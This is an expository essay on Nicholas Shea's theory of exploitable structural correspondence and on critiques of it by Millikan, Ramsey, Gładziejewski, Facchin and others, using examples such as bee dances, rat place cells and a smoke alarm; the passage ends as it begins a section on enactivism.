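# Nicholas Shea on exploitable isomorphism and structural representation

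## Why is a matching structure not enough for representation?

Nicholas Shea is a philosopher of mind and cognitive science at the University of London's Institute of Philosophy. In "Exploitable isomorphism and structural representation" (2014, listed in Oxford's repository as *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*), he asks when a match in structure between some representations and the world helps determine what those representations are about.

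This question is part of a larger one about how a physical state can be about something, which Shea calls the content question in his later book, *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). A thought about how much pasta to cook is a state of somebody's brain, yet it is about pasta. Written words plausibly get their meaning from the thoughts of the people who use them, but thoughts cannot all get theirs from further thoughts, or the explanation would never end. The vehicle is the physical item that does the representing, such as a neuron's firing or a mark on paper. The content is what the vehicle represents, and it determines when the vehicle is correct or mistaken.

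A map shows why matching structure seems to be part of what makes something a representation. In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* (2013, drafted in 2010), Shea uses the example of his own map of Oxford, where the vehicles are marks on the paper and the contents are places in the city. If one mark is closer to a second than to a third, the same is true of the places they stand for. A one-to-one mapping that preserves chosen relations, such as this one, is an isomorphism. Someone who wants the shortest walk can measure the routes on the map and trust that the shortest on paper is the shortest on the ground.

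Mirroring Oxford is not enough to make a map represent Oxford, and the same goes for states in the brain, because mirroring is extremely easy to come by. It may seem to be enough because a map can be useful without carrying correlational information about its reader's location. A state carries correlational information about the world by occurring more or less often when some condition holds. The dot on a car's satellite navigation carries this kind of information because it moves as the car moves. A printed map carries none about where its reader is standing, but the reader can still use it to plan a route that is new to them.

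### Why isomorphisms are so easy to find

Shea uses his son's parent-and-child music class to illustrate the problem. Each adult brings exactly one child, so parenthood pairs every child with a different adult. But one could also pair the children with the adults at random. With four children and four adults, there are 24 possible one-to-one pairings, and all of them exist at once in the mathematical sense. One follows a real relation between people, but mathematically it is no more special than the other 23. Unless we specify relations that a pairing must preserve, every pairing counts as an isomorphism, and the two sets only need to be the same size for one to exist.

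Adding relations looks as if it should cut the number down. Suppose the families sit in a circle, each child with its parent. Let f be the function that takes each child to the child on its left, so that f(a) = b, f(b) = c, f(c) = d and f(d) = a. Let g do the same for the adults, and let I be the pairing by parenthood. Then for every child x:

I(f(x)) = g(I(x))

Moving one place left and then looking up the parent leads to the same adult as taking these steps in the opposite order. Shea calls this a functional isomorphism between f and g.

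The catch is that some matching g exists whatever the pairing. Choose any f and any I. To find where g should send an adult y, go back from y to the child paired with y, apply f, and return to the adults:

g(y) = I(f(I⁻¹(y)))

Here I⁻¹ is the pairing run backwards. Substituting I(x) for y cancels the inner steps and leaves g(I(x)) = I(f(x)), which is the condition for a match. If the pairing is scrambled, so that a goes with C, b with A, c with D and d with B, the recipe gives g(C) = A, g(A) = D, g(D) = B and g(B) = C. This function on the adults matches "next child to the left" perfectly under the scrambled pairing, even though nobody would think to name it and it has nothing to do with where the adults are sitting (the adult to A's left is B, not D).

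The question of whether *some* function on the adults matches f is therefore trivial. It is hard only when both functions are specified beforehand. Of the 24 pairings, only four take left-hand neighbours to left-hand neighbours, because once a has a partner, the seating determines the other pairs. With ten families, only ten of 3,628,800 pairings would do so. Such a match is also useful, because if parenthood preserves the seating for some natural reason, a person can find out who sits to the right of A by looking only at the children.

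The same point applies to other relations, such as Shea's example of dominance in a group of macaques. If we pair the monkeys with any equally numerous set of items, however we like, and say that one item "outranks" another exactly when the first item's monkey dominates the second's, the items mirror the hierarchy. By the same reasoning, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already matched the settlements, mountains and rivers of India, so if matching were enough for representation, the Survey of India would not have needed to spend years drawing maps.

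Shea credits the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (1996) with the clearest statement of this objection. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, traces worries about trivial isomorphisms back to at least Newman in 1928. Williams adds that a theory based only on matching structure would count any structure as a representation and leave what it represents radically indeterminate. On such a theory, if the pebbles represent India, they also represent every other collection with enough members. Shea lists Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, and Robert Cummins, as rejecting the conclusion that a bare match cannot be the basis of content.

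Counting only natural relations, such as distance or angle, would exclude relations defined just to produce a match. Shea (2018) thinks this requirement is too demanding, and that excluding the other relations would need a principled reason anyway. The honeybee's dance raises a different problem, since its natural relations do match but the bees seem to make no use of the match.

### Millikan's isomorphism requirement

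The bee example comes from Ruth Millikan, whose theory of content is the main target of Shea's 2013 essay. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees watch and then fly out. The angle of the dance to the vertical corresponds to the direction of the nectar relative to the sun. Millikan calls the dancer the producer of the representation and the watching bees its consumers. She works out what a dance represents by looking at past occasions when the watchers' response led to survival and reproduction, and asking what had to be true of the world for that response to succeed. There had to be nectar where the bees flew, so the dance represents nectar at that place, and a dance that sends bees to an empty field is mistaken. Theories that base content on biological function in this way are called teleosemantic.

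A signal's success can depend on many conditions that the signal does not represent. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, the collection that contains Shea's essay, give the example of beavers that slap their tails when they sense danger. The beavers that hear the slap can flee only if they have oxygen, but the slap does not represent oxygen. According to Millikan, this is because the slap maps onto danger. Its time and place vary with the time and place of the danger, and not with anything about oxygen. On her view, every representation belongs to a system with a mapping rule of this sort. In the bee dance, for example, rotating the dance by ten degrees rotates the direction it represents by ten degrees.

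Millikan uses isomorphism to explain what she calls productivity. Perhaps no bee ever danced at 84 degrees to the vertical while the system was evolving, but such a dance would still have a content, since the rule covers it. Much more ambitiously, she also holds that isomorphism, or "picturing", is the basic representing relation, and that biological function is needed only to explain how a representation can be false. "Teleosemantic theories are piggyback theories," she wrote in 2004, in a passage that Shea quotes, meaning that they depend on some more basic account of representing. If isomorphism is that account, the liberality objection seems to apply directly to her view.

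### The bees and the scrambled code

Shea's defence is that Millikan does not need isomorphism for the bigger job. He sets two codes for distance side by side.

| Waggles in the dance | Orderly code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

The distances are illustrative, not field measurements; in another example, Shea (2008) has three waggles send the bees 150 metres rather than 100. In the orderly code, the distance is always 300 metres divided by the number of waggles, so a natural relation among dances matches a natural relation among places. The scrambled code only lists a distance for each number of waggles. It is still a functional isomorphism, because "one waggle more" corresponds to the function that takes 75 to 300, 300 to 60, 60 to 150 and 150 to 100.

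Suppose the watching bees had been disposed to fly the scrambled distances, and dancers had given one waggle when nectar lay 75 metres away, two when it lay 300 metres away and so on, often enough to be worth acting on. The watching bees would then have found their nectar, and the scrambled code would give the contents of the dances. Millikan is committed to this result and accepts it, saying that the functions defining an isomorphism may be "as bizarre, as gruelike, as you please" ("grue" is Nelson Goodman's invented colour word, a standard example of an artificial category).

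The isomorphism is real, but the bees don't use it. A bee that sees three waggles and flies 100 metres relies on the correlation between three waggles and nectar at 100 metres. It doesn't use the relation between three waggles and four. In 2018, Shea says he had already argued this in the 2014 paper, and notes that on the standard description a bee takes only one dance as input. He adds the example of vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. One can define a relation among the calls that mirrors how high off the ground each predator usually is, but the monkeys respond to the sound of each call without comparing calls.

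The orderly code does have some advantages over the scrambled one. It extends to new cases, since its rule implies that six waggles would mean 50 metres, while the scrambled code's list has no entry for six. It also reduces the effect of mistakes. A bee that miscounts by one waggle misses by 60 metres on average under the orderly code and by about 150 metres under the scrambled one. Shea grants the first advantage in the 2013 essay, where he also suggests that orderly codes are easier to build and so more likely to turn up in nature. He makes the general point about errors in the 2018 book. His claim that the scrambled code would be just as good holds only if each dance is equally reliable, a condition he states. These advantages help explain why bees would end up with an orderly code, but they don't show that any bee uses a relation between dances when it decides where to fly, which is the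 kind of use Shea cares about. Someone who thought it was enough for the order to be useful to the species over many dances would disagree with him about what counts as structural representation.

Shea concludes that Millikan has the order of explanation backwards. The bees succeeded in the past because nectar tended to lie in a certain place when a dance had a certain form. A mathematical pairing of dances with places explains nothing by itself, since countless other pairings exist too. The history of successful use selects one mapping, which then states the contents. That mapping is a product of the theory of content, so it cannot also be its foundation. Shea finds the same idea in a 2003 passage where Millikan says that the way the consumers are designed to react determines the semantic rules. The beavers seem to fit his reading as well. A pairing of slaps with oxygen levels exists, as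 any pairing does, but danger is singled out because slaps and danger actually go together.

Shea means this to help Millikan. If the isomorphism plays no part in fixing content, then it does not matter to her theory that isomorphisms are easy to find, and the objection from liberality fails. Ryder and colleagues accordingly present his essay as a friendly amendment. Millikan seems to have resisted amendments. The reviewer of the collection for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found her replies to her thirteen critics generous, but said that she conceded almost nothing.

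The defence works for bees but does not explain the map of Oxford. A person planning a walk compares distances on the paper with one another, and correlation alone does not explain how that produces a good new route. Shea sketched an answer at the end of the 2013 essay and returned to the problem the following year. In the abstract of *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, he gives two reasons why nobody had managed to base content on matching structure. First, isomorphisms are too plentiful when nothing constrains the candidate relations among the vehicles. (In 2013 he had placed the lack of constraint mainly among the things represented, but the recipe for g runs in either direction, so a lack of constraint on one side is enough.) Second, in many cases where there is a clear isomorphism, the system uses the representations without relying on it. He takes the second problem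 as a clue to solving the first. An isomorphism can help to fix content only if the system uses it, and so only if it is usable.

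## When is a structural correspondence exploitable, and when is it exploited?

In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, Shea argues that one class of isomorphisms, the exploitable ones, can be content-constituting, meaning that the match in structure can be part of what gives the vehicles their content. This is a stronger claim than that one structure can represent another. Shea (2018) gives the example of a list of names in which, by stipulation, the relative size of the print represents the relative height of the people. A relation between the names then represents a relation between the people, but only because of the stipulation, so the list would mean the same thing even if it showed everybody's height incorrectly.

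Shea ties content to use because he thinks the point of ascribing contents is to explain behaviour. An animal succeeds because it represented the world correctly, or fails because it misrepresented it. The pairing of pebbles with Indian towns has never helped anybody find a town, so it can't explain anybody's success. A correspondence that a system relies on can explain success, which makes it the right sort of thing to fix content. The account therefore has to say which correspondences a system can rely on, and what relying on one involves.

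### From the map of Oxford to a definition

At the end of the 2013 essay, Shea takes the idea of an exploitable relation from Godfrey-Smith and applies it to isomorphisms between natural relations. Such an isomorphism is exploitable if the consumer can detect the relation between the vehicles and respond to it, and if the corresponding items in the world can affect whether the consumer's behaviour succeeds. The map of Oxford meets both conditions, because its owner can easily read positions on the paper, and the positions of places in the city affect how long a walk takes. He exploits the isomorphism when he uses the map to pick the shortest route. Shea thought a consumer that knew the code could in principle use any unnatural isomorphism too, but that natural ones were "easier codes to crack".

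The 2018 version starts from a looser kind of match, which Shea calls a structural correspondence. Let V be a relation between vehicles and H a relation between things in the world. V corresponds to H if there is a function f that takes each vehicle to a thing in the world such that, for all i and j:

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

The double arrow means "if and only if", so two vehicles stand in relation V exactly when the things they map to stand in relation H. On a map, V might be "less than 5 cm apart" and H "less than 5 km apart". Unlike an isomorphism, f can map two vehicles to the same thing, so two brain cells could correspond to the same place.

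Taken alone, the formula is as easy to satisfy as isomorphism was, because V can be any set of pairs at all. Shea calls a structural correspondence exploitable only if it also meets two conditions:

- **Sensitivity:** processing in the system is systematically sensitive to V.
- **Significance:** H, and the things it relates, are significant to the system.

Sensitivity is causal. Processing in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, responds to which cells activate which other cells, but not to the cells' colour or their position within a layer. "Systematically" means that the relation has the same sort of effect whichever vehicles it holds between. If V comes in degrees, as the delay between two cells firing does, its effects must vary with the degree in some regular way. Shea leaves the question of exactly what counts as regular to the general philosophy of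 science.

He adds that V must exist independently of how later processing reacts to the vehicles. This requirement responds to the psychologist Randy Gallistel, whose idea of a "functioning isomorphism" partly inspired the account, but who also accepts isomorphisms that exist only through an interpretive code. Without the requirement, arbitrary relations would be allowed again, much as they were by the recipe for g in the music class. If a system had a look-up table that gave a separate reaction for each symbol, we could call two symbols "related" whenever the reactions to them were related, and then say that the system is sensitive to this relation.

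The sensitivity and significance conditions rule out two different ways a match can fail to be useful. If the colours of a rat's brain cells happened to mirror the layout of its surroundings, the rat could not use the match, because nothing in its brain responds to those colours. If a relation that its brain does respond to mirrored only something irrelevant to the rat's life, relying on the match would not help it. Shea's 2018 account no longer requires the relations on both sides to be natural, although he expects that those that matter to an organism will mostly be natural anyway. On this view, the Survey of India's achievement was to make distance on paper, which people can readily see, correspond to distance on the ground, which mattered to the colonial government.

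He also stops relying on a consumer. A single hippocampal cell that fires while the rat is planning has no obvious consumer, because its activity has to combine with that of many other cells before it affects what the rat does.

Shea argues that explaining use in terms of exploitability is not circular, even though "exploitable" sounds like "usable", because his definition mentions only sensitivity and significance. Whether a correspondence is exploitable also depends on the system as it is now. To a child who has not learned to count, "one", "two" and "three" are just sounds, and it doesn't help that some relation on them mirrors the order of the numbers. Once the child has learned the sequence by rote, each word tends to bring the next to mind, which gives the child a relation it can use. Before that, the correspondence was at most potentially exploitable.

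### What exploitation adds

Significance depends on what Shea calls task functions. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly, for example from many starting points, and that has been stabilised by evolution, by learning or by its contribution to the organism's survival. Returning to a place with food is a task function of a rat that can get there by several routes and has learned to go there because it found food.

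An exploitable correspondence is exploited when it plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system performs its task functions, through an algorithm that runs on the vehicles and the relation V. Shea holds that when V relates two vehicles in such a case, this represents that H relates the corresponding things. He offers this as a sufficient but not necessary condition for content, because content can also be based on correlation.

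The word "unmediated" excludes relations that explain success only through their connection with something else. Suppose the links between a rat's cells mirrored differences in light intensity even more accurately than they mirrored distances. Distance would still be the better candidate for what the links represent, because differences in length make one route quicker than another. Light could explain the rat's success only because it correlated with distance.

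The philosopher Frances Egan objects that a preference for unmediated explanations reflects the interests of whoever is explaining. Shea replies that the difference lies in the causes. A rat once reached food efficiently because it set off from a particular spot in a maze. There may also have been a black dot on the floor there, but the dot did not help the rat reach the food. That seems right about the dot, but it doesn't settle every case. Shea admits that it may be unclear whether a frog succeeds in catching its prey because the prey is a fly or because it is a flying, nutritious object.

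Real correspondences are also only approximate. Links between cells could map onto distances in indefinitely many slightly different ways, and Shea doesn't simply choose the most accurate. He suggests asking which correspondence would most improve the system's chances of performing its task functions if it held more accurately, and most reduce them if it held less accurately. Sometimes several correspondences meet this test equally well, and the content is then indeterminate between them.

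A toy car devised by Robert Cummins shows how a correspondence can be present without being exploited. A pin runs along a slit in a card and steers the wheels, so that the car turns right where the slit is to the right of centre. If the slit has the same bends as the track, the car gets round without hitting the sides. Shea supposes that getting to the end is a task function of the car, and that the pin starts at the point on the card that matches the car's starting position. The car doesn't detect where it is as it moves. Its turning wheels move the pin a corresponding distance along the card, so the car relies on the match between distances on the card and distances on the track. If a sensor instead constantly moved the pin to match the car's current position, the card would have the same shape and the car could make the same turns, but the car would no longer be exploiting the match between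 distances.

### Vervets and rats

The alarm calls of vervet monkeys satisfy the formula but not the definition. Let f map each call to its predator, let H be the relation "usually found higher off the ground than", and let V hold between two calls whenever H holds between their predators. V then corresponds perfectly to H. Height arguably matters to the monkeys, which look up when they hear the eagle call. But they don't compare calls, so V fails the sensitivity condition and doesn't represent height or anything else. The calls still represent predators, because the monkeys exploit the correlation between each call and its predator.

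Shea's main positive example is the rat's place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when the animal is in a particular location. One might fire only when the rat is in the top right corner of a box, and the rat could use this to learn that pulling a lever in that corner brings food. That would be another use of correlation, and it wouldn't involve any relation between cells. The cells also aren't arranged in the brain like the places they respond to. So location-specific firing doesn't show that the rat has a map.

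For Shea, the important relation between the cells is co-activation. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, probably because the rat's exploration builds associations between cells that fire in succession. When the rat is resting or asleep, the cells also fire "offline", in sequences that aren't driven by its current location. Some replay routes it has taken, and others match a route it is about to take. Shea cites Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) for sequences that lead to places where a rat has found a reward, and Ólafsdóttir and colleagues (2015) for sequences that lead to places where it has only seen food placed.

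These findings are about the order in which cells fire. Shea adds the supposition that the rat activates several sequences that end at the food, picks the one that takes the least time to unfold, and follows that route. He calls this algorithm a simplification and thinks the search probably runs across all the cells in parallel. If something like it is correct, the rat's brain is sensitive to co-activation, distance matters to getting food, and the match between co-activation and distance helps explain how the rat reaches the food efficiently from different starting points. Co-activation of two cells would then represent that the places they correspond to are close together.

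The neuroscientist John Krakauer doubts that the sequences cause the navigation. In his 2022 reply, Shea cites newer evidence from humans, published by Liu and colleagues in 2020, but agrees that the evidence is "not yet conclusive". The behaviour might instead draw on a successor representation, which stores, for each place, how often other places can be expected to follow it. Shea thinks that this would still be a representation, because the brain would compute over it in performing a function. But his claim about what co-activation represents depends on the rat's brain working roughly as he supposes.

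An invented example shows how much the links would matter. Five places lie a metre apart around a ring-shaped track, in the order N, A, F, C, B and back to N. The rat's nest is at N and there is food at F. Cells n, a, f, c and b each fire at the place with the same letter. Cells a and c then exchange links, but every cell still fires where it did before.

| Links | Which cells activate each other | Shortest sequence from n to f | Resulting walk |
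|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | n–a, a–f, f–c, c–b, b–n | n, a, f | 2 m, through A |
| Scrambled | n–c, c–f, f–a, a–b, b–n | n, c, f | 3 m, through B and C |

With the scrambled links, the rat plans to go to C and then to F. Even if it takes the shorter way to C, it walks three metres instead of two. Each cell still correlates with its place as well as before, so the rat can recognise F when it arrives. But it plans a worse route because the links no longer match the distances.

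The scrambled links still form a ring, and they would match the track perfectly if c stood for A and a stood for C. But c fires at C and the rat uses it accordingly, which rules out this mapping. In this case, correlation determines which place each cell represents, and the links can then represent correctly or incorrectly which places are close. Shea thinks that links can sometimes both determine which place a cell represents and represent which places are close. A new cell that had never responded to any location could come to represent one purely through its links to the other cells, like an unlabelled point on a map.

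### One map or a series of representations?

Shea distinguishes structural representations from what Godfrey-Smith calls organised sign systems. The honeybee's dances are organised, since the relations between dances mirror the relations between directions, but each dance is a separate representation used on a separate occasion. A structural representation is a single representation whose parts work together in one episode of behaviour, even if they become active one after another, as place cells do.

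The philosopher Elisabeth Camp questions whether the rat is on the right side of this line in her review of the 2018 book, *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*. She accepts that the offline sequences show that the match between co-activation and the layout of places is significant for what the rat represents. But the rat might be using a series of representations instead of a single one. She describes three systems that could all find a route:

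- **A list (her System 1).** The brain keeps a list of pairs of cells between which the rat has passed, such as "1 to 2" and "2 to 4". It assembles possible routes from pairs that share a cell, gives each route a number for its length, and picks the lowest.
- **Chains (System 2).** The brain replays sequences from past journeys and joins them where they share an endpoint until it has a route from start to goal. It keeps track of how long each route takes to unfold and picks the shortest.
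- **Spreading activation (System 3).** Activity spreads from the starting cell to every cell that has previously been active with it, and then to their partners, until it reaches the goal. The brain switches off cells on dead ends, and the rat heads for a neighbouring place whose cell is still active.

Camp points out that these systems would go wrong in different ways. The list and the chains need memory and a series of steps, so they can miss part of the search or introduce copying errors. But they also produce a stable record of each route, which the brain might use for something else. Spreading activation is the most like a paper map, where moving one mark changes its distance from all the others at once.

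In his reply, Shea says that the list would not be a structural representation, because each entry is like a little sentence and co-activation would at most have helped to write the list. He also concedes that the list is consistent with much of the replay data he had cited. He does count the chains as structural representations, since the brain uses the time between one cell's firing and the next to track how far apart the places are, and does so in the same way across many sequences. But he agrees with Camp that the chains wouldn't deserve the name "cognitive map", which he reserves for spreading activation.

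So a structural representation need not be a map, and the existing evidence doesn't establish that the rat has either. In principle, an experimenter could test for the list by disturbing the links between cells after the rat has learned its way around. A rat with a list should still find the short route, because the list would be unchanged, while a rat that relied on the links should go wrong, as in the ring.

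All of this depends on Shea's definition of a structural representation, which is stricter than most. Heemskerk and Piccinini, in *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, observe that other definitions, including Gallistel's, require only that a relation between vehicles mirror a relation in the world, while Shea requires it to represent that relation. They worry that his usage differs from that of the mind sciences. Under the looser definitions, the bees' dances would presumably count as structural representations too.

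In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea replies that almost every system of representations mirrors what it represents in some way, so he wants to keep the term for cases that meet a stronger condition. This is partly a choice about words, but he also has a psychological reason. When a relation between vehicles has its own content, that limits what else the system can represent. A rat that uses co-activation to represent that two places are close together can't also use it to represent that one is more dangerous than the other.

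## Does the account meet the challenges raised by Ramsey, Gładziejewski and their critics?

Shea's account explains what fixes a representation's content, whereas the philosopher William Ramsey asked in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) what entitles a scientist to call something a representation at all. He argued that cognitive scientists use the word for almost any state that comes between a stimulus and a response. His job description challenge is to show that such a state does the job of a representation. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the challenge with kidneys. If a physiologist said that kidneys use representations to filter blood, and then described the structures and hormones involved, we would understand how kidneys filter blood but not why any of it counted as representing.

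According to Morgan, Ramsey is guided by the ordinary idea that a representation is about something, that it can be wrong, and that what it is about makes a difference to what it causes. A theory must also explain how a brain state can have these features when there is nobody inside the brain to interpret it.

Ramsey thinks that indicators fail to qualify as representations. A fuel gauge correlates with the fuel in the tank, and the driver reads it to find out how much is left. A cell in a frog's visual system correlates with passing flies, but nobody reads it. To Ramsey, the cell is only a link in a causal chain that ends with the frog's tongue snapping out. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, compares indicators to the firing pin of a gun. The pin usually touches the bullet only when someone has pulled the trigger, and guns have pins because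 of this connection, but the pin doesn't represent the trigger.

Ramsey thinks internal models meet his challenge because they work as scale models do for engineers. The brain can operate on the model instead of the thing itself, and the results are useful because the two share a structure.

Ramsey's question about what makes something a representation is easy to confuse with Shea's question about its content. Ramsey thinks Millikan confuses the two when she says that adrenaline represents situations that call for exertion because its function is to ready the body for them. Even if that is the right content for adrenaline, it doesn't explain why adrenaline is a representation at all. The abstract of *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* is about content and doesn't mention Ramsey's challenge.

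Shea's answer does help with a problem in Ramsey's. Any model matches many things, so something has to determine which of them it is a model of. Ramsey says the behaviour a scientist wants to explain determines this. On his view, a map in a rat's brain represents the maze because the scientist's theory is about how the rat gets around the maze. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then not have been about anything in particular until scientists studied the rats. On Shea's account, the rat's own history of finding food determines what its map represents.

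*Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* notes that some philosophers take exploitability to determine what a representation is about, while others take it to determine whether something is a representation at all. For Shea it seems to do both, since a relation gives a state content only where the relation helps to explain how a system performs its functions. But his account is more permissive than Ramsey's, because he allows correlation, as well as structure, to give a state content in this way.

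### Gładziejewski's four conditions

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, tries to meet Ramsey's challenge with a job description taken from maps. He defends predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and that input. The predictions come from a "generative model", whose structure is supposed to mirror the causes of the input. For example, a variable in the model might correspond to tigers by making roars and black stripes more likely, as tigers do.

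Shea's paper came before this work. The Aristotelian Society scheduled his talk on *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* for January 2014, and Gładziejewski cites the published version for the idea that a similarity must be exploitable. Gładziejewski's four conditions only partly overlap with Shea's.

| Gładziejewski's condition | How a map meets it | Shea's account |
|---|---|---|
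| Structural similarity | Distances on the map mirror distances on the ground | Requires a structural correspondence, which need not be one-to-one |
| Guidance of action | The traveller's success depends on the match | Requires the match to help explain how the system performs its task functions |
| Detachability | Someone in Europe can study a map of Tokyo | Has no such condition, although place cells that fire offline would meet it |
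| Detectable error | A traveller who keeps getting lost can tell that something is wrong | Has no such condition; a representation can be wrong without the system noticing |

Detachability comes in degrees. A driver using satellite navigation is in contact with the city, but the map still guides decisions about turns not yet in view. Detecting an error doesn't reveal its source. Someone who gets lost in New York may have a bad map, or may have a good map but think they are in Upper Manhattan when they are in Brooklyn.

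Gładziejewski requires all four conditions because he thinks that fewer would count obvious non-representations as representations. A key works only because its shape matches the lock, but nobody thinks it represents the lock. Since Shea doesn't require detachability or detectable error, he needs another way to exclude the key. He could say that no algorithm runs on the key's notches and the relations between them. That seems right, but it depends heavily on what counts as an algorithm. The slotted card in Cummins's toy car does little more than push a pin from side to side, yet Shea is willing to say that the car exploits it.

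### Does the match itself cause success?

In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) propose that a system exploits a similarity when the similarity causes the system to succeed. They rely on James Woodward's theory of causation, on which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, intervening on X alone would change Y. Here X is how closely the representation matches its target, and Y is how well the system performs its task.

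An obvious objection is that nobody can change the match between a map and a maze without changing the map or the maze. So if an experimenter disrupts the map in a rat's brain and the rat gets lost, an objector can say that the structure of the map alone caused the failure. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the structure of the map explains what the rat does, but not whether it succeeds, because success also depends on the maze.

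The invented ring-shaped track, with the nest at N and food at F, can illustrate their reply. Suppose an experimenter can swap places A and C on the track, and can also swap the links of cells a and c. Suppose too that each cell still fires at the place with its letter. The rat follows the shortest sequence of cells from n to f.

| | Original track (N, A, F, C, B) | Rearranged track (N, C, F, A, B) |
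|---|---|---|
| Learned links | 2 m | 3 m |
| Scrambled links | 3 m | 2 m |

Scrambling the links makes the walk longer on the original track and shorter on the rearranged one. Across all four combinations of links and track, we can predict how well the rat will do from whether the links match the track, but not from the links alone.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski add that a closer match helps only up to a point. A map that included every detail would be too cumbersome to use, and a statistical model that fitted past data too closely would make worse predictions.

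Their argument supports Shea's claim that a correspondence can explain success, and it makes the explanation explicitly causal. They also predict that disturbing the links between a rat's place cells would make the rat worse at finding food, in proportion to the damage to the correspondence.

But Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, point out that the same argument works for the frog. If its cell still fired, but no longer when flies were present, the frog would snap its tongue as before and catch nothing. So the correlation between firing and flies is as relevant to success as any structural match. This is a problem for anyone who hoped that causal relevance would distinguish structural representations from indicators, but not for Shea, who thinks that systems can exploit both kinds of relation.

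### Do indicators exploit structure too?

Morgan goes further and argues that there is no distinction between structural representations and indicators, because anything that qualifies as one also qualifies as the other. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms. The strip indicates the temperature, but its possible shapes also mirror the order of possible temperatures. Morgan concludes that structural representations are not distinctively mental, since even plants have them.

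Nirshberg and Shapiro reach a similar conclusion by imagining a series of spring scales. The first spring stretches by a centimetre for every gram, but only in whole steps, so it stays the same length for all weights between one gram and two. Its length still mirrors weight, though coarsely. Other springs have steps of two grams, four grams and so on, until the last one moves only when the load reaches 100 kilograms. That spring is just a switch, but there is no obvious point in the series where the springs stop mirroring weight. Nirshberg and Shapiro infer that indicators are the simplest structural representations.

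Gładziejewski and Miłkowski had already replied to Morgan with the example of a scrambled thermostat, which resembles Shea's scrambled bee code. If the shape of the thermostat's strip at 33 degrees were closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34, the thermostat would still work as long as each shape switched the furnace correctly, but a map scrambled in this way would be useless. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also think that models give a system an internal source of control. A person who knows a route by heart can react to landmarks, turning left at the church, whereas someone following satellite navigation is guided by what the device has stored.

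Nirshberg and Shapiro think the thermostat example leaves out how exploitation helps to determine which structures resemble each other. One could develop this point by saying that the shapes of the thermostat's metal strip are related in whatever way their effects on the furnace are related, but Shea's 2018 account doesn't allow such relations.

The spring scales look more like the bees' dances, which Shea counts as organised but not as structural representations. Shea gives another example in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure* (2023), neurons whose firing rate represents a number of items, with similar rates representing similar numbers. The scales and the thermostat seem at most to be organised in this way, because each is in one state at a time and nothing in them responds to a relation between states.

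Facchin's version of the objection is more ingenious, because he looks for a structure that every indicator needs and finds it in timing. If the room warms from 17 to 33 degrees in an hour, the strip has to change from its 17-degree shape to its 33-degree shape in the same hour, or it will misrepresent the temperature. Similarly, he argues, if the leopard comes before the eagle, the leopard call of Shea's vervets has to come before their eagle call, or monkeys may die. He concludes that any system guided by indicators exploits at least this match in timing.

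If each call comes when its predator does, however, the calls will automatically be in the same order as the predators. The monkeys don't have to notice which call came first. The match in timing helps them only because each call correlates with its predator, so it doesn't play the unmediated role that Shea requires. Even if Facchin were right, the calls would still represent predators on Shea's view. Shea would lose a distinction between two ways of getting content, but he wouldn't have to give up either one.

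### The smoke alarm

Facchin's larger aim is to show that structural representations fail Ramsey's challenge. He is willing to assume that Shea's theory, or another one, can supply their content. He objects that simple devices could meet all of Gładziejewski's conditions without doing anything we would recognise as representing.

Facchin finds robots with indicators that seem to meet the detachability condition, which may look like the hardest one for an indicator to meet. Harvey and colleagues used artificial evolution to design a robot that visually tracked a moving target. When the target was out of sight, the robot spun round to look for it, because a noisy unit in its network kept feeding its own output back into itself. Facchin also argues that indicators can detect errors, citing a robot built by Bovet. The robot's motors ran only when its sensory state differed from the one that its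 other senses led it to expect.

Facchin's main example is a smoke detector on a ceiling. Fires in the building also produce a heavy smoke that stays near the floor after the fire is out, where the detector can't sense it. An engineer therefore adds a capacitor that stores charge during the fire and releases it slowly afterwards. A longer fire produces more heavy smoke and also leaves more charge, so the alarm keeps ringing while the smoke lingers. The engineer then adds a timer that turns the alarm off unless a heat sensor confirms that there was a fire. According to Facchin, the capacitor now meets all four conditions but still acts only as a battery, and we can understand the device perfectly well without talking about representation.

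One could instead conclude that the capacitor does represent the smoke. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski might be open to this, since they expect structural representations to range from very simple ones to the mental models people reason with. Facchin resists it because he thinks it would make representations far too common, and calling something a representation would then explain little.

The smoke alarm is a harder case for Shea than the vervets. It stops at the right time only if the charge runs down at about the same rate as the smoke clears, and nothing in the device detects the heavy smoke and corrects the charge. The alarm is a lot like Cummins's car, which gets round the track because distances on the card match distances on the ground. If the car exploits a correspondence, it is hard to see why the alarm doesn't. Shea may have to accept the alarm as a very simple case of structural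 representation.

How bad this would be depends on what we want from the theory. Ramsey wants scientists' use of "representation" to stay close to the ordinary one, and by that standard it is a serious problem if a capacitor represents smoke. Shea wants contents that explain success and failure. The match between charge and smoke does explain why the alarm stops on time, although talk of content doesn't seem to add much to the engineer's explanation.

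### Does similarity produce content?

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, in *Similarity-Based Cognition*, accept that structures in the brain can mirror the world and that animals may succeed because of it, but they deny that this gives the structures any content. They hold a view called radical enactivism, on which much of cognition involves no representational content.

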